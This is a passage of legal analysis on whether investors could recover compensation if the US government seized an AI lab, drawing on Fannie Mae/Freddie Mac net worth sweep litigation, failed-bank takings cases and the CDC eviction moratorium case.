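He distinguished *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), in which the Supreme Court found a taking after the president ordered federal control of coal mines affected by strikes. Pewee was already producing coal when the president issued the order, so it could expect either to run its mine undisturbed or to be paid. AI labs are closer to Pewee's position than to Saratoga's, because no law let a regulator place an AI lab in conservatorship when their investors put in money.

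Two years later the Federal Circuit applied the same rule to a bank whose owner said it was solvent. Golden Pacific National Bank in New York had issued yellow certificates of deposit, which it treated as customers' investments rather than money it owed them. In June 1985 the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, investigated on a tip and concluded that the certificates were ordinary deposits. Rumors of the investigation started a run, and the Comptroller declared the bank insolvent and closed it.

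In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States*, a bank's owner argued that the government had destroyed the value of its shares, a loss unrelated to who could enter the bank's premises. Schall (1994) held that the claim failed whether the closure was treated as a physical seizure or a regulatory taking. The physical seizure theory failed because the bank had no right to keep the Comptroller out. The regulatory taking theory required a reasonable expectation that the government had upset, and nobody who invests in a bank can reasonably expect regulators not to enforce banking law. Even a mistaken closure would not help the owner's case. It might violate the owner's right to due process, but the Claims Court cannot hear a due process claim because the Due Process Clause does not require the government to pay money.

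The Supreme Court declined to review *California Housing*, according to a Justice Department brief, so the rule rests on the Federal Circuit's own authority.

One part of *Golden Pacific* favors AI labs. The bank's owner had cited *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a law forcing a company to disclose trade secrets could be a taking. Schall replied that trade secrets were different, because excluding others is what makes something a trade secret. Much of a lab's value lies in model weights and training methods that it keeps secret. But Clevenger had cited another part of *Monsanto*, under which a company has no takings claim if it knowingly hands over data in exchange for permission to sell a product. If Congress made government access or control a condition of a license, labs that took the license would have a weaker claim.

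### Why the direct claims in *Fairholme* failed

The Federal Circuit's *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States* (2022) resolved eight appeals over the net worth sweep. Most of the shareholders sued for themselves, and one, Andrew Barrett, also sued on behalf of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Claims Court had dismissed the direct claims but let Barrett's derivative claims continue, and the Federal Circuit dismissed those too.

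The government first argued that the claims were not against the United States, because the FHFA had been standing in for the companies' managers, who renegotiate loans all the time. Judge O'Malley, writing for the court, answered that the FHFA had adopted the sweep by using a statutory power to put the public's interests ahead of the companies', which no private manager has. The court could therefore consider the claims.

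The shareholders brought takings and illegal exaction claims, saying the sweep had taken their right to dividends and to a share of the companies' assets in a liquidation. The court treated this as a complaint that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid the Treasury too much. As in the AIG appeal, such a loss belongs to the company.

The shareholders had a somewhat better argument than AIG's did. The Treasury already owned senior stock in both companies, and the sweep moved value from the other shareholders to it. They pointed out that Prost's AIG opinion had described such a transfer to a controlling shareholder as a possible "separate harm". The court replied that Prost had been discussing Delaware's exception for controlling shareholders, which Delaware's Supreme Court had abolished while the *Fairholme* appeals were pending. (Virginia law governed these claims, but everyone agreed that it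 was the same on this point.)

That reply could matter for an AI lab, because it also covered Prost's remarks about the government physically taking existing shares. An investor whose own shares the government seized should still have a direct claim, since the lab would have lost nothing. But the investor would have to argue this from general principles rather than cite the AIG ruling as having settled it.

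**Fiduciary duty.** A fiduciary must put someone else's interests first. The shareholders said the FHFA owed them this duty as conservator, citing cases in which courts had imposed it on the receivers of failed banks. The court thought *Collins* ruled this out, because the 2008 law let the FHFA act for its own benefit and the public's. The shareholders also said the Treasury owed them a duty as controlling shareholder. But that duty would come from state common law, not from the Treasury's agreements with the companies, and the Claims Court cannot hear such claims under the Tucker Act.

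**Implied contract.** The shareholders argued that when the companies' boards consented to conservatorship, the FHFA implicitly promised to preserve the companies' assets and restore the companies to health. The shareholders were not parties to any such agreement, so they had to show that it was meant to benefit them personally and not just as owners. Their complaints described a promise to look after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the court held that an indirect benefit through the value of their shares was not enough.

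Joseph Cacciapalle, another shareholder, relied on an actual contract: his stock certificates, which gave him rights to dividends and liquidation payments. He argued that the FHFA had taken over the companies' obligations under the certificates and that, because the FHFA was part of the government, his contract was now with the United States.

The court disagreed, holding that the FHFA was not acting as the government when it took over an existing private contract. It therefore treated the agency as the United States for the claim that the sweep took shareholders' property, but as a private party for the claim that the sweep broke their contracts. The court distinguished the claims by where each duty came from. The FHFA drew its power to adopt the sweep from a federal statute, whereas the companies had made the promises in the certificates before the FHFA took over.

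The ruling left shareholders free to bring the contract claim against the FHFA in a different court, and that claim led to the $812 million judgment Orrick reported. The D.C. Circuit had already called such claims "obviously direct". The shareholders' loss was the same in both kinds of suit, but the contract claims relied on rights the certificates gave the shareholders themselves, while the takings claims depended on the companies' right to their net worth.

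**The right to sue.** Cacciapalle also argued that if the 2008 law stopped shareholders from suing on the companies' behalf, the law itself had taken something valuable from them. The court answered that nobody had held that the law barred constitutional claims. The only other claim he identified was that the FHFA had breached a fiduciary duty to the companies. The FHFA owed them no such duty, so he lost nothing by being unable to sue over it.

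### The claims on behalf of the companies

Barrett sought money for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rather than for himself, so he avoided the standing problem in the AIG suit. His contract and fiduciary claims still failed, because the D.C. Circuit had ruled in *Perry Capital* that the 2008 law transferred shareholders' power to bring such claims to the FHFA. The Federal Circuit held that the shareholders in that case had also represented Barrett's interests, so he could not argue the point again.

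*Perry Capital* had not covered constitutional claims, and the court decided those on their merits. It rejected the takings claim, relying on the failed-bank cases. It held that once Congress had authorized the FHFA to put the companies into conservatorship, the companies no longer had the right to exclude the government from their property, including their net worth, so they had no property interest for the sweep to take. The court added that the boards had consented to a conservator with very broad powers.

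The illegal exaction claim failed because the Supreme Court had decided in *Collins* that the sweep was authorized. Barrett's remaining claim, that the president could not freely remove the FHFA's director, failed for lack of a remedy. The Treasury secretary had approved the sweep jointly with the FHFA, and Presidents Obama and Trump could have told their Treasury secretaries to stop it at any time.

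In a footnote, the court said that its reasoning about property would also defeat the shareholders' direct takings claims, so the shareholders would have lost even if the claims had belonged to them.

### Did the court stretch the bank rule?

The bank cases are not very close precedents for the sweep. Saratoga and its owner knew about the seizure law from the start, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had been in business for decades when Congress passed the 2008 law. O'Malley answered in a companion case decided the same day that heavy regulation had always limited what the two companies' shareholders could expect.

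A more serious difference is that Saratoga's owner lost control of the business but kept its claim to any surplus. Under the law that applied to Saratoga, any money left after the receiver had paid the institution's debts and expenses went to its shareholders. The sweep took that surplus from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders. A company can accept that regulators may take control of it without accepting that they may keep all its future profits, but the court did not distinguish between the two.

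Barrett's lawyers made a related argument when they asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. They said the government could not avoid paying for property by passing a law that declared it no longer private (Cooper, Thompson and colleagues 2022, *Barrett v. United States*). They quoted *Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies v. Beckwith*, a 1980 Supreme Court decision that held that a government may not turn private property into public property "by ipse dixit", meaning merely by saying so.

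The petitioners argued that other appeals courts ask whether a new restriction fits long-standing legal traditions. In 2002, for example, the First Circuit refused to let a recent state law defeat Philip Morris's property rights in its trade secrets, because the state could not identify an older legal principle behind the law. The petitioners also objected that the government had never disputed on appeal that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned their earnings, and that the court had raised the point without asking for briefs on it.

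The lawyers were right that a power Congress created in 2008 is a weak basis for saying the companies never owned their later profits. Their argument about consent is less convincing, because the boards had agreed to the conservatorships and the companies had drawn billions from the Treasury. In 2023, the Supreme Court declined to hear Barrett's petition and three others from the same ruling.

*Fairholme* suggests that if Congress passed a law allowing the government to take over an AI lab, and the government used it a few weeks later, the law could defeat a takings claim even by people who had invested years earlier. The lab's investors would reply that *Fairholme* concerned companies that Congress had created and regulators had long supervised. Clevenger's treatment of *Pewee Coal* supports this argument.

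### The attack on the conservatorships themselves

The investor Washington Federal, Austin's police retirement fund and an individual shareholder objected to the takeover as well as the sweep. They said the FHFA had no legal grounds to take control of two companies that were not insolvent. They also said that officials had obtained the boards' consent through "misrepresentation and duress", and that the law had protected the directors from liability for agreeing. The FHFA then ended shareholder votes, stopped dividends and had the shares removed from the New York Stock Exchange.

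The court never examined whether any of this was true. *Washington Federal v. United States* (O'Malley, 2022) relied on a 2001 decision about Rith Energy, a coal company that the government had refused a mining permit. The company challenged the refusal through a process Congress had set up, lost at the first stage and dropped its appeal. When it then sued in the Claims Court, it could argue only that a lawful refusal had taken its property, not that the refusal was unlawful.

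The 2008 law likewise provided only one way to challenge a conservatorship, which was for the company to sue in a district court within 30 days. Nobody had done so, and the Claims Court therefore had to assume the takeovers were lawful. That ended the exaction claim, because an exaction is illegal by definition.

The takings claim failed because the shareholders had based it on the same alleged illegality. The court held that it would have failed anyway, because shareholders in companies subject to such a powerful conservator had no property interest that the takeover could violate. The court also held that the claim belonged to the companies.

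The shareholders argued that the 30-day right belonged to the companies, which the FHFA now ran. O'Malley replied that shareholders could have used it on the companies' behalf. She did not explain how this was consistent with the provision that transferred shareholders' rights to the FHFA as soon as it became conservator. The court also did not decide whether the arrangement denied shareholders due process, because the Claims Court cannot award money for due process violations.

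Congress could write a similar deadline into a law on AI labs. If it did, the lab or its investors would have about a month to challenge the takeover, probably with little access to the government's evidence. After that they could ask for compensation for a lawful taking, but they could no longer use the argument that won at the AIG trial.

### The $133 billion suit

Bryndon Fisher and two other holders of preferred stock tried again to bring a claim on behalf of the companies. They calculated that the sweep had given the Treasury about $81 billion more from Fannie Mae, and $52 billion more from Freddie Mac, than it would have received under the original agreements. In August 2025 the Federal Circuit ruled against them in what appears to be the last decision in the case.

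Judge Stark (2025) explained in *Fisher v. United States* that the company is the real plaintiff in a derivative suit, so when Barrett lost this claim, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost it too. If investors in a seized lab sued on its behalf, the first final ruling on the merits could likewise bind all the other investors.

Fisher's group said Barrett's side had not represented the companies properly. They argued that the *Fairholme* plaintiffs had neglected the derivative claim on appeal because they would make more money from their direct claims, which would have paid shareholders instead of the companies. Stark said that only representation "so grossly deficient as to be apparent to the opposing party" could excuse a later plaintiff. Barrett had won on the derivative claims in the Claims Court, defended that ruling on appeal and then gone to the Supreme Court. Fisher's group had also filed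 its own brief in *Fairholme*.

They also relied on a new Supreme Court decision, *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023). A state law let officials sell a home to collect unpaid property tax and keep all the proceeds. The Court held that keeping the amount above the debt was a taking, and said a government could not "sidestep the Takings Clause by disavowing traditional property interests" in things it wanted to keep.

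This was a good precedent for the shareholders because the government was entitled to some of the money but kept the rest too, and the Court had refused to let the state use a statute to avoid liability. The comparison has limits, because the homeowner's tax debt was a fixed amount, whereas the Treasury's stock still carried a large unpaid preference.

Stark said a change in the law could reopen a finished claim only if it was momentous, like the 1954 ruling against school segregation, and that *Tyler* was not. He also thought *Fairholme* was consistent with *Tyler*, because the *Fairholme* court had considered history and precedent as well as the 2008 law. But that history consisted mainly of the failed-bank cases from 1992 and 1994, neither of which involved a government that kept a healthy company's surplus.

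Even if the earlier loss had not bound Fisher's group, Stark's panel would have had to follow *Fairholme* as precedent. Only the Supreme Court, Congress or the full Federal Circuit could change the rule for later cases.

### If the government runs the company, who can sue it?

These rulings seem to leave nobody to bring the case. The courts said the claim belonged to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the FHFA controlled both companies and had agreed to the sweep, so it was not going to sue the United States over its own decision. An earlier petition to the Supreme Court, which Bradford quoted in *$FNMA #FANNIEGATE*, described the problem as a claim by "one federal government agency against another for conduct they did together".

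The Federal Circuit had faced this problem before, in *First Hartford Corporation Pension Plan & Trust v. United States* (1999). Two troubled savings banks had made an agreement with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as a condition of merging to form Dollar Dry Dock Bank of New York. After the merged bank failed, a shareholder sued the United States on the bank's behalf. The law on failed banks transferred shareholders' rights to the FDIC in the same words that Congress later used for the FHFA, but the court let the shareholder sue.

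When the case returned to the Claims Court, the court said the exception had depended on both the shareholder's direct interest in the outcome and the FDIC's "manifest conflict of interest". Ordinary derivative suits rest on a similar idea.

In 2019 the Claims Court applied *First Hartford* to the sweep and let Barrett's suit proceed. The D.C. Circuit had already refused to do so in *Perry Capital*, reasoning that Congress had transferred all of the shareholders' rights and that a court could not add an exception just because derivative suits exist to deal with conflicts of interest. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it gives the conservator sole control over claims against itself.

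The Federal Circuit avoided choosing between these views in *Fairholme*. It followed *Perry Capital* on Barrett's contract and fiduciary claims only because the D.C. Circuit had already decided the issue for all shareholders. On his constitutional claims, the Federal Circuit said it did not need to address *First Hartford* because he would lose anyway. It remarked, however, that the FHFA's powers were very different from the FDIC's, which suggests it might not have extended the exception.

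The courts did consider whether the government had taken the companies' property, and concluded that it had not, so it is not quite accurate to say that no one could sue. They have not decided whether a conservator with a conflict of interest can block a constitutional claim that has merit. Investors in a seized AI lab could cite *First Hartford* in the Claims Court, but a takeover law could weaken their position by expressly barring shareholders from suing on the company's behalf.

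Winning such a suit might also bring the shareholders little. While the sweep was in force, any damages paid to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have increased their net worth, and the Treasury would have collected the increase the next quarter. Under the 2021 terms, the damages would instead raise the Treasury's liquidation preference by the same amount, so the government would largely be paying itself unless a court also changed those terms.

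## The contract claim that won $812 million

The shareholders who finally won money over the net worth sweep argued that the FHFA, while running Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had broken the companies' contracts with their shareholders.

### A share as a contract

When a company issues stock, it agrees to give the holder certain rights, such as a share of any dividends it pays. The terms are in documents like the stock certificate, the company's charter and its bylaws. They also include the corporate law that governs the company. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have federal charters, so their shareholders' contracts included the 2008 law that lets the FHFA act in its own interests as well as the companies', as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (Ginsburg, 2026). (This is a different case from the Federal Circuit's *Fairholme* ruling on takings.)

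The shareholders relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that courts read into every contract. They did not claim that the companies owed them any particular dividend. The covenant matters most when a contract leaves a decision to one side. That side breaks the covenant if it acts arbitrarily or unreasonably and so denies the other side what it reasonably expected when they made the contract.

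Suppose a shop pays its landlord a percentage of its sales as rent, and the lease lets the shopkeeper choose the opening hours. If the shopkeeper opened for only one hour a month to avoid paying rent, the lease's terms would allow it. The landlord could still have a claim under the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, because nobody would sign such a lease expecting that.

The trial judge, Royce Lamberth, dismissed the whole case in 2014, but the D.C. Circuit revived the claim against the FHFA in 2017. The FHFA had argued that the 2008 law overrode any duty under state contract law. But the law lets a conservator cancel burdensome contracts within a reasonable time after its appointment. The judges took this to mean that any contracts the conservator did not cancel stayed in force.

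In 2018 Lamberth dismissed the remaining contract claims except one, that the FHFA had breached the covenant by ending any chance of dividends.

### How to measure the loss

Before trial, Lamberth decided what kinds of loss the jury could consider. He summarized his reasons in *Berkley Insurance Co. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

The shareholders wanted to claim the dividends they would eventually have received without the sweep, but Lamberth did not let them. The companies would first have had to pay down the Treasury's liquidation preference, which they could not do unless the FHFA and the Treasury changed their agreements. He found too little evidence that the agencies would have changed them.

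The judge did let the shareholders claim that their shares had lost value. Investors will pay something for a chance of future dividends, even if none is likely soon, and the sweep removed that chance. On August 17, 2012, the day the government announced it, the two companies' common and junior preferred shares together lost about $1.6 billion in market value. (Junior preferred stock ranks behind the Treasury's senior preferred stock but ahead of common stock.) The shareholders measured their damages by that drop.

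This approach avoided the problem that had left AIG's shareholders with nothing. Judge Wheeler had refused to value AIG's stock at a price that the government's own loan was supporting. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders were challenging the sweep, which came four years after the rescue. The rescue was already supporting the share price before the sweep was announced, so they could measure the sweep's effect without asking what the shares would have been worth had there been no rescue.

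### The two trials

The first trial began in October 2022 and ended on November 7 with a deadlocked jury. The second began in late July 2023. The shareholders called twelve witnesses, including former managers of both companies and three experts, according to *Fannie Mae/Freddie Mac*, a page by KTMC, one of their law firms. Two experts told the jury that the sweep was unprecedented in US financial history.

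Edward DeMarco, who was the FHFA's acting director when it agreed to the sweep, conceded on cross-examination that the companies would have been much better protected against a downturn with another $111 billion on their books. They paid the Treasury roughly that much extra in 2013 because of the sweep.

After ten hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found for the shareholders on August 14, 2023, and awarded $612.4 million. Lamberth later added prejudgment interest, which compensates a plaintiff for the time between the loss and the judgment.

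| Shareholders | Jury award | Prejudgment interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae junior preferred | $299.4 million | $199.7 million | $499.1 million |
| Freddie Mac junior preferred | $281.8 million | None | $281.8 million |
| Freddie Mac common | $31.2 million | None | $31.2 million |
| All three classes | $612.4 million | $199.7 million | $812.1 million |

Only the Fannie Mae class received this interest. Delaware law governed its claims and Virginia law governed Freddie Mac's, which probably explains the difference.

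The jury awarded about 38 percent of the $1.6 billion drop. Part of the difference probably comes from Fannie Mae's common stock, which counted toward the $1.6 billion but was not in any of the three classes.

The classes covered investors who held shares on December 7, 2021, and anyone who bought those shares from them before the final judgment, according to BLB&G's *In re Fannie Mae/Freddie Mac Senior Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement Class Action*. An investor who owned shares when the price fell but sold them in the week after the announcement would get nothing for them.

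The FHFA and the companies asked Lamberth to set the verdict aside. He refused in March 2025, and they appealed. They made five arguments, according to Orrick's summary, and the D.C. Circuit rejected all of them on July 24, 2026.

### Why *Collins* did not bar damages

The FHFA relied most heavily on *Collins*, in which the Supreme Court said that the ban on restraining the conservator protects the FHFA's business decisions from review, and that the agency could reasonably have thought the sweep was in the public's interest. The FHFA argued that a jury therefore could not find the same decision unreasonable.

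At oral argument in April, the FHFA's lawyer said the agency had clear authority to act in its own interest instead of putting the shareholders first (Foretek 2026, *FHFA Says High Court Ruling Dooms Shareholder Verdict*).

Judge Ginsburg, writing for the court, answered that the *Collins* shareholders had wanted a court to cancel the sweep. Damages would leave it in place, and the FHFA could even adopt another sweep later.

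He also thought the two cases involved different kinds of reasonableness. In *Collins*, the question was whether the FHFA could reasonably believe that the sweep would help the public. The jury had to decide whether the sweep was consistent with shareholders' reasonable expectations. A government action can help the public even if no investor had any reason to expect it.

Evidence about timing was therefore more useful than in the suits to cancel the sweep. Two weeks before the announcement, the FHFA and the Treasury had received a report showing that the companies' profits in the latest quarter exceeded the 10 percent dividend. Officials responded with a "renewed push" to adopt the sweep. The jury could conclude from this timing that the FHFA had defeated the shareholders' expectations, even if it had acted within its powers.

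The FHFA replied that the 2008 law was part of the shareholders' contracts, so they should have expected the agency to put the public first. Ginsburg agreed that the law could affect shareholders' expectations. But Lamberth had told the jurors about the FHFA's power to act in its own interests and let them decide how much that mattered.

Ginsburg's distinction between damages and court orders is sensible, but it does not perfectly fit the wording of the law, which bars courts from "affecting" the conservator's work as well as restraining it. Damages could affect that work, since an agency that has just lost $812 million may well act differently next time. The court gave a better defense of his reading in 2017, when it reasoned that if the companies' contracts remained in force during the conservatorship, shareholders needed some remedy when the FHFA broke them.

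His reasoning also limits who could win a similar case. Ginsburg wrote that if the FHFA sold new shares and then adopted another sweep, the buyers could not call it unprecedented, because they would have known that the agency considered it a reasonable option. The government could make a similar argument against people who bought newly issued stock in an AI lab after officials had openly discussed taking part of its profits.

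### Broad discretion and specific terms

A party generally cannot breach the implied covenant by doing something the contract expressly allows. The FHFA said its contracts with shareholders left no gap for the covenant to fill, because the 2008 law let it do whatever it judged was in the companies' best interests or its own.

Ginsburg disagreed. The law gave the FHFA broad discretion but did not mention anything like the sweep. Under Delaware and Virginia law, a party with "sole discretion" must still use it in good faith. He quoted a Delaware decision holding that such discretion gives "more reason for the implied covenant to apply, not less."

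The FHFA cited three Delaware cases in which the covenant did not apply, but the contracts in those cases set more specific rules. One let investors remove a partner only if holders of 75 percent of the partnership interests consented and decided in good faith that removal was necessary. Another let majority investors act "exclusively in their own interests", but certain changes that hurt one class of investors needed the consent of most of that class. The third gave both sides complete discretion over whether to go through with a share purchase.

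If an AI lab's charter gave the government general authority to act for national security, investors could still argue that the government had used that authority unreasonably. Their claim would be much weaker if the charter said the government could collect all the lab's profits, because they would have agreed to that.

### A breach in 2012, not in the future

The FHFA also argued that the shareholders had sued too soon. It said the sweep prevented the companies from paying dividends at some unknown time in the future. That made the suit a claim for anticipatory breach, which means that someone has made clear in advance that they will not keep a promise.

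This was a serious objection because neither Delaware nor Virginia allows a claim for anticipatory breach once one side has done everything it agreed to do, and the shareholders had done so when they paid for their shares. Lamberth had already dismissed their claim about liquidation rights for this reason.

Ginsburg held that the dividend claim was different because the shareholders alleged a breach that had already happened, even though its effects would last into the future. They said the FHFA had a continuing duty to act in good faith and had broken it in August 2012 by eliminating any chance of dividends, not that it would fail to pay a dividend in some later year.

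The distinction is narrow, since the sweep also made payments on liquidation less likely. A claim's success can depend heavily on how shareholders describe their loss.

### Whether the sweep caused the loss

The FHFA pointed out that the share prices had recovered some of their losses in the weeks after the announcement. But its own expert's study of the price changes listed other events that might explain the recovery. In October 2012, for example, a Fannie Mae survey found growing confidence in the housing market, and the FHFA published a more favorable forecast of how much the companies would need from the Treasury. Ginsburg concluded that the jury could attribute the recovery to good news about the companies rather than to investors changing their minds about the sweep.

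The FHFA also said that the price might have fallen on August 17 because the same amendment required the companies to shrink their own mortgage holdings by 15 percent a year instead of 10 percent. But Joseph Mason, an expert for the shareholders, testified that the sweep was the overriding cause, and other witnesses described the mortgage change as minor.

Finally, the FHFA argued that a price drop in 2012 did not prove that shareholders were still worse off. When the shareholders' lawyer asked Mason whether the $1.6 billion in damages persisted, he answered "yes". That answer alone is weak evidence, but the FHFA had not rebutted it, and the jury had also heard that all the companies' profits still went to increase the Treasury's preference. Having won at trial helped the shareholders, because appeals judges may overturn a jury's finding only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. Ginsburg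 therefore did not have to decide whether he would have believed Mason.

### Claims that pass to later buyers

Many class members had bought their shares after August 2012, when the price already reflected the sweep. The FHFA argued that these investors had lost nothing and that any claim belonged to the people who had sold them the shares.

Delaware and Virginia have identical statutes, taken from a model law called the Uniform Commercial Code, that give the buyer of a security "all rights in the security" that the seller had. Delaware courts distinguish these from the seller's personal rights. An investor who was tricked into buying stock keeps the fraud claim after selling the shares, but a claim that the company violated its charter passes to the buyer with the shares.

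Ginsburg put the sweep in the second group because it had damaged the shares themselves. Lamberth had compared a share to a bundle of sticks, each representing a right. The sweep had removed one of the most valuable sticks, and the drop in price was only a way of measuring that damage. Everyone who later owned the share received a smaller bundle.

The FHFA cited a 2025 ruling by another appeals court that the right to collect a dividend does not pass to a buyer. Ginsburg replied that the case involved a single dividend that a company had already declared. Failing to pay such a dividend hurts whoever was supposed to receive it but doesn't reduce the value of a later buyer's share.

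The ruling is less certain for Freddie Mac's shareholders because neither side found a Virginia case on the question. Ginsburg predicted that Virginia's courts would follow Delaware's, as they often do in corporate cases.

Ginsburg had less patience with the FHFA's argument about New York, which has a separate statute that passes claims on to the buyers of bonds. The FHFA said New York would not have needed that statute if the Uniform Commercial Code already did the same thing. Ginsburg wrote that the argument assumed the court was "too incurious or too lazy" to notice that New York first passed the statute in 1950, 12 years before it adopted the code.

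The rule can produce odd results. An investor who sold at the low price in August 2012 suffered a real loss but can't collect, while someone who bought those shares and kept them can. Buyers in 2012 probably paid little extra for a claim that would take 14 years and two trials to win, though in theory the share price included its value. Investors in a lab who sold their shares in a panic after a takeover might give up their contract claims in the same way.

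### The $48 billion that the court refused

Some investors, mainly insurance companies, had sued separately from the classes and wanted much more. They asked for the original price of the shares, which their expert put at about $48 billion, on two legal grounds.

The investors sought restitution, which meant getting their money back in return for giving up their shares. Lamberth had ruled this out because he read the 2008 law as barring every remedy except ordinary money damages. Ginsburg thought that went too far, because whether a remedy is barred depends on its effect rather than its label. But he agreed that the law barred restitution here, since it would have canceled the investors' contracts, ended their ownership and forced the FHFA to rearrange how the companies were financed.

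**Reliance damages** repay what someone spent because they trusted a contract. Courts normally use them when they cannot tell what the person would have gained if the other side had kept its word. Here the shareholders had themselves estimated that gain at $1.6 billion, and they were asking for 30 times as much in reliance damages. Ginsburg found no reason to think that Delaware or Virginia courts would allow it.

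The investors answered that their full loss was impossible to measure, since Lamberth had not let them claim future dividends. Ginsburg said they had misunderstood that decision. Lamberth had rejected the claim because it was too speculative that they had lost any dividends at all, not because the amount was hard to calculate. The investors had also done nothing to develop the reliance theory for four years, then tried to add it just before the first trial.

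### Who pays

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, not the Treasury, will pay the judgment if it stands. Fannie Mae's *Second Quarter 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) puts the company's share at $299.4 million in damages and $199.7 million in prejudgment interest. Fannie Mae also owes 5.01 percent annual interest on both amounts from March 2024 until it pays. By the end of June 2026, it had recorded about $558 million in expenses for the case.

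The Treasury will bear much of the cost indirectly, because money that the companies pay to shareholders would otherwise have increased its liquidation preference.

The case may not be over. Fannie Mae said on July 29 that "further action" was under consideration. The usual deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case was October 22, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days, and a request for rehearing would also have delayed it. As of early December, there were no reports of either request.

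The $812 million judgment is about 0.6 percent of the more than $133 billion that Bryndon Fisher's group sought for the companies in the takings suit. That group counted what the Treasury had collected beyond the old dividend. The jury based its award only on how far the share price fell on one day in 2012, when the Treasury already ranked ahead of the shareholders and few people expected them to receive anything soon.

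## Seizures that no law authorized

If government officials took over an AI lab in an emergency, a court might decide months later that the statute they had relied on did not authorize the seizure. The owners would then have proved that the seizure was unlawful, but not that the government owed them anything for it.

For most of the past century, courts held that an official who takes property without authority from Congress has not taken it for the government. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Hooe v. United States* (1910), holding that such a taking "is not the act of the government". A government agency had rented all of a building except the basement, then used the basement too. Congress had set aside $4,500 for the year's rent and specified that this was full payment for the building. The owners sued for more and lost, because only Congress can commit public money.

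At the AIG trial, Judge Wheeler treated the government's demand for AIG's stock as an illegal exaction, and therefore not a taking, because no law authorized it. Under this rule, owners could lose a takings claim for that reason, then lose the exaction claim because no law required the government to return anything.

### The eviction moratorium

In 2024 the Federal Circuit adopted a more generous rule in a case about a nationwide ban on evictions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued the ban in September 2020 to protect tenants who could not pay their rent. It reasoned that evicted people would move into crowded homes and shelters and spread COVID-19. Tenants still owed the rent. The CDC relied on a 1944 law that lets it make regulations to stop diseases from spreading between states. Congress extended the order by a month, the CDC extended it several more times, and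 it lasted nearly a year.

Landlords challenged the order almost immediately, and a district judge ruled it unlawful but left it in force while the government appealed. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let the judge's ruling take effect, saying the landlords were "virtually certain" to show that the CDC had exceeded its authority.

By then another group of landlords, led by Darby Development, had sued for compensation in the Claims Court. The government had spent months defending the moratorium as lawful, but now argued that it had been unauthorized and so could not be a taking. The court agreed and dismissed the case.

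The Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Prost (2024), in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, assumed that the CDC had exceeded its powers. She held that an act can still be "authorized" for the purposes of a takings claim if it is "chargeable to the government". It usually will be if officials met two conditions:

- They acted within the normal scope of their duties, for example by trying in good faith to carry out an act of Congress.
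- They did not violate an explicit prohibition or some other clear sign that Congress did not want the property taken.

Prost drew these conditions mainly from a 1998 Federal Circuit decision about a drilling permit. She argued that they also explained the results of older cases, including these:

| What officials did | Could it be a taking? | Prost's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Took land for a dam, allegedly outside the area that Congress had told them to survey (1888) | Yes | The Secretary of War had reasonably judged what the dam needed |
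| Dropped shells and fuel tanks on or near a ranch beside a gunnery range (1965) | Yes | This was part of their general duties, and no statute forbade it |
| Occupied land on an army general's orders (1920) | Not until the Secretary of War approved | Congress had given the power only to the Secretary |
| Proposed expanding a military base onto private land (1978) | No | Congress had twice rejected the expansion |
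| Took permanent rights over land for the Air Force (1980) | No | Congress had required the military to get its consent first |

The CDC met both conditions. Preventing the spread of disease was its job, and several judges had accepted its reading of the 1944 law before the Supreme Court rejected it. Congress had not forbidden the moratorium and had extended it. Prost also thought the government's position led to an absurd result, in which officials could occupy private property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because "they had no business being there in the first place".

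The landlords also had to show that the moratorium had physically taken their property and not merely regulated it. Prost relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found a physical taking when California made farms admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. She reasoned that if the California rule violated an owner's right to exclude people, so did forcing landlords to house tenants who paid no rent. If officials occupied a lab's offices and data centers, the lab could make the same argument, but its investors would still have to show that the claim belonged to them and not to the company.

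### The case against the new rule

Judge Dyk, who had written the car dealers' decision, dissented. He accepted that a taking can be unlawful in some respects, as when officials misjudge who owns a piece of land or violate an unrelated statute. But he thought officials could not create a taking by exceeding the statute that gave them their power. He wrote that neither the Supreme Court nor the Federal Circuit had ever held the government liable for a taking in that situation. In his view, the 1888 case did not help the landlords, because the statute in that case had allowed the Secretary of War to take whatever land the dam needed.

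The Supreme Court's language supports Dyk's position more than Prost's. In 1925, for instance, the Court held that without authority "even an intentional taking cannot support an action for compensation". Prost's reading fits the results of the cases, but it makes some of their broad language unnecessary.

Dyk was less convincing about what owners should do instead. He said they could ask a court to stop the unlawful act, and noted that the Darby landlords had never tried. But other landlords had tried almost from the start, and the moratorium still lasted nearly a year. A court order ending it would not have compensated anyone for the months already lost.

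Dyk later cited a 1765 case in which an English court held the king's messengers personally liable for entering John Entick's home and taking his belongings without legal authority. He inferred that the founders expected people to sue the official in such cases, not the government. But he noted that Congress has since protected federal officials from personal liability for wrongs they commit in the course of their jobs, and has barred most such suits against the government over policy decisions. The owners of a seized lab therefore could not count on being able to sue the officials personally.

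The full Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in June 2025, with three judges dissenting. The order is attached to the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), in which the government asked for more time to decide whether to go to the Supreme Court. Judge Chen voted against rehearing because he thought Prost had followed the court's precedents correctly. But he considered both meanings of "authorized" reasonable and wrote that only the Supreme Court could settle the matter.

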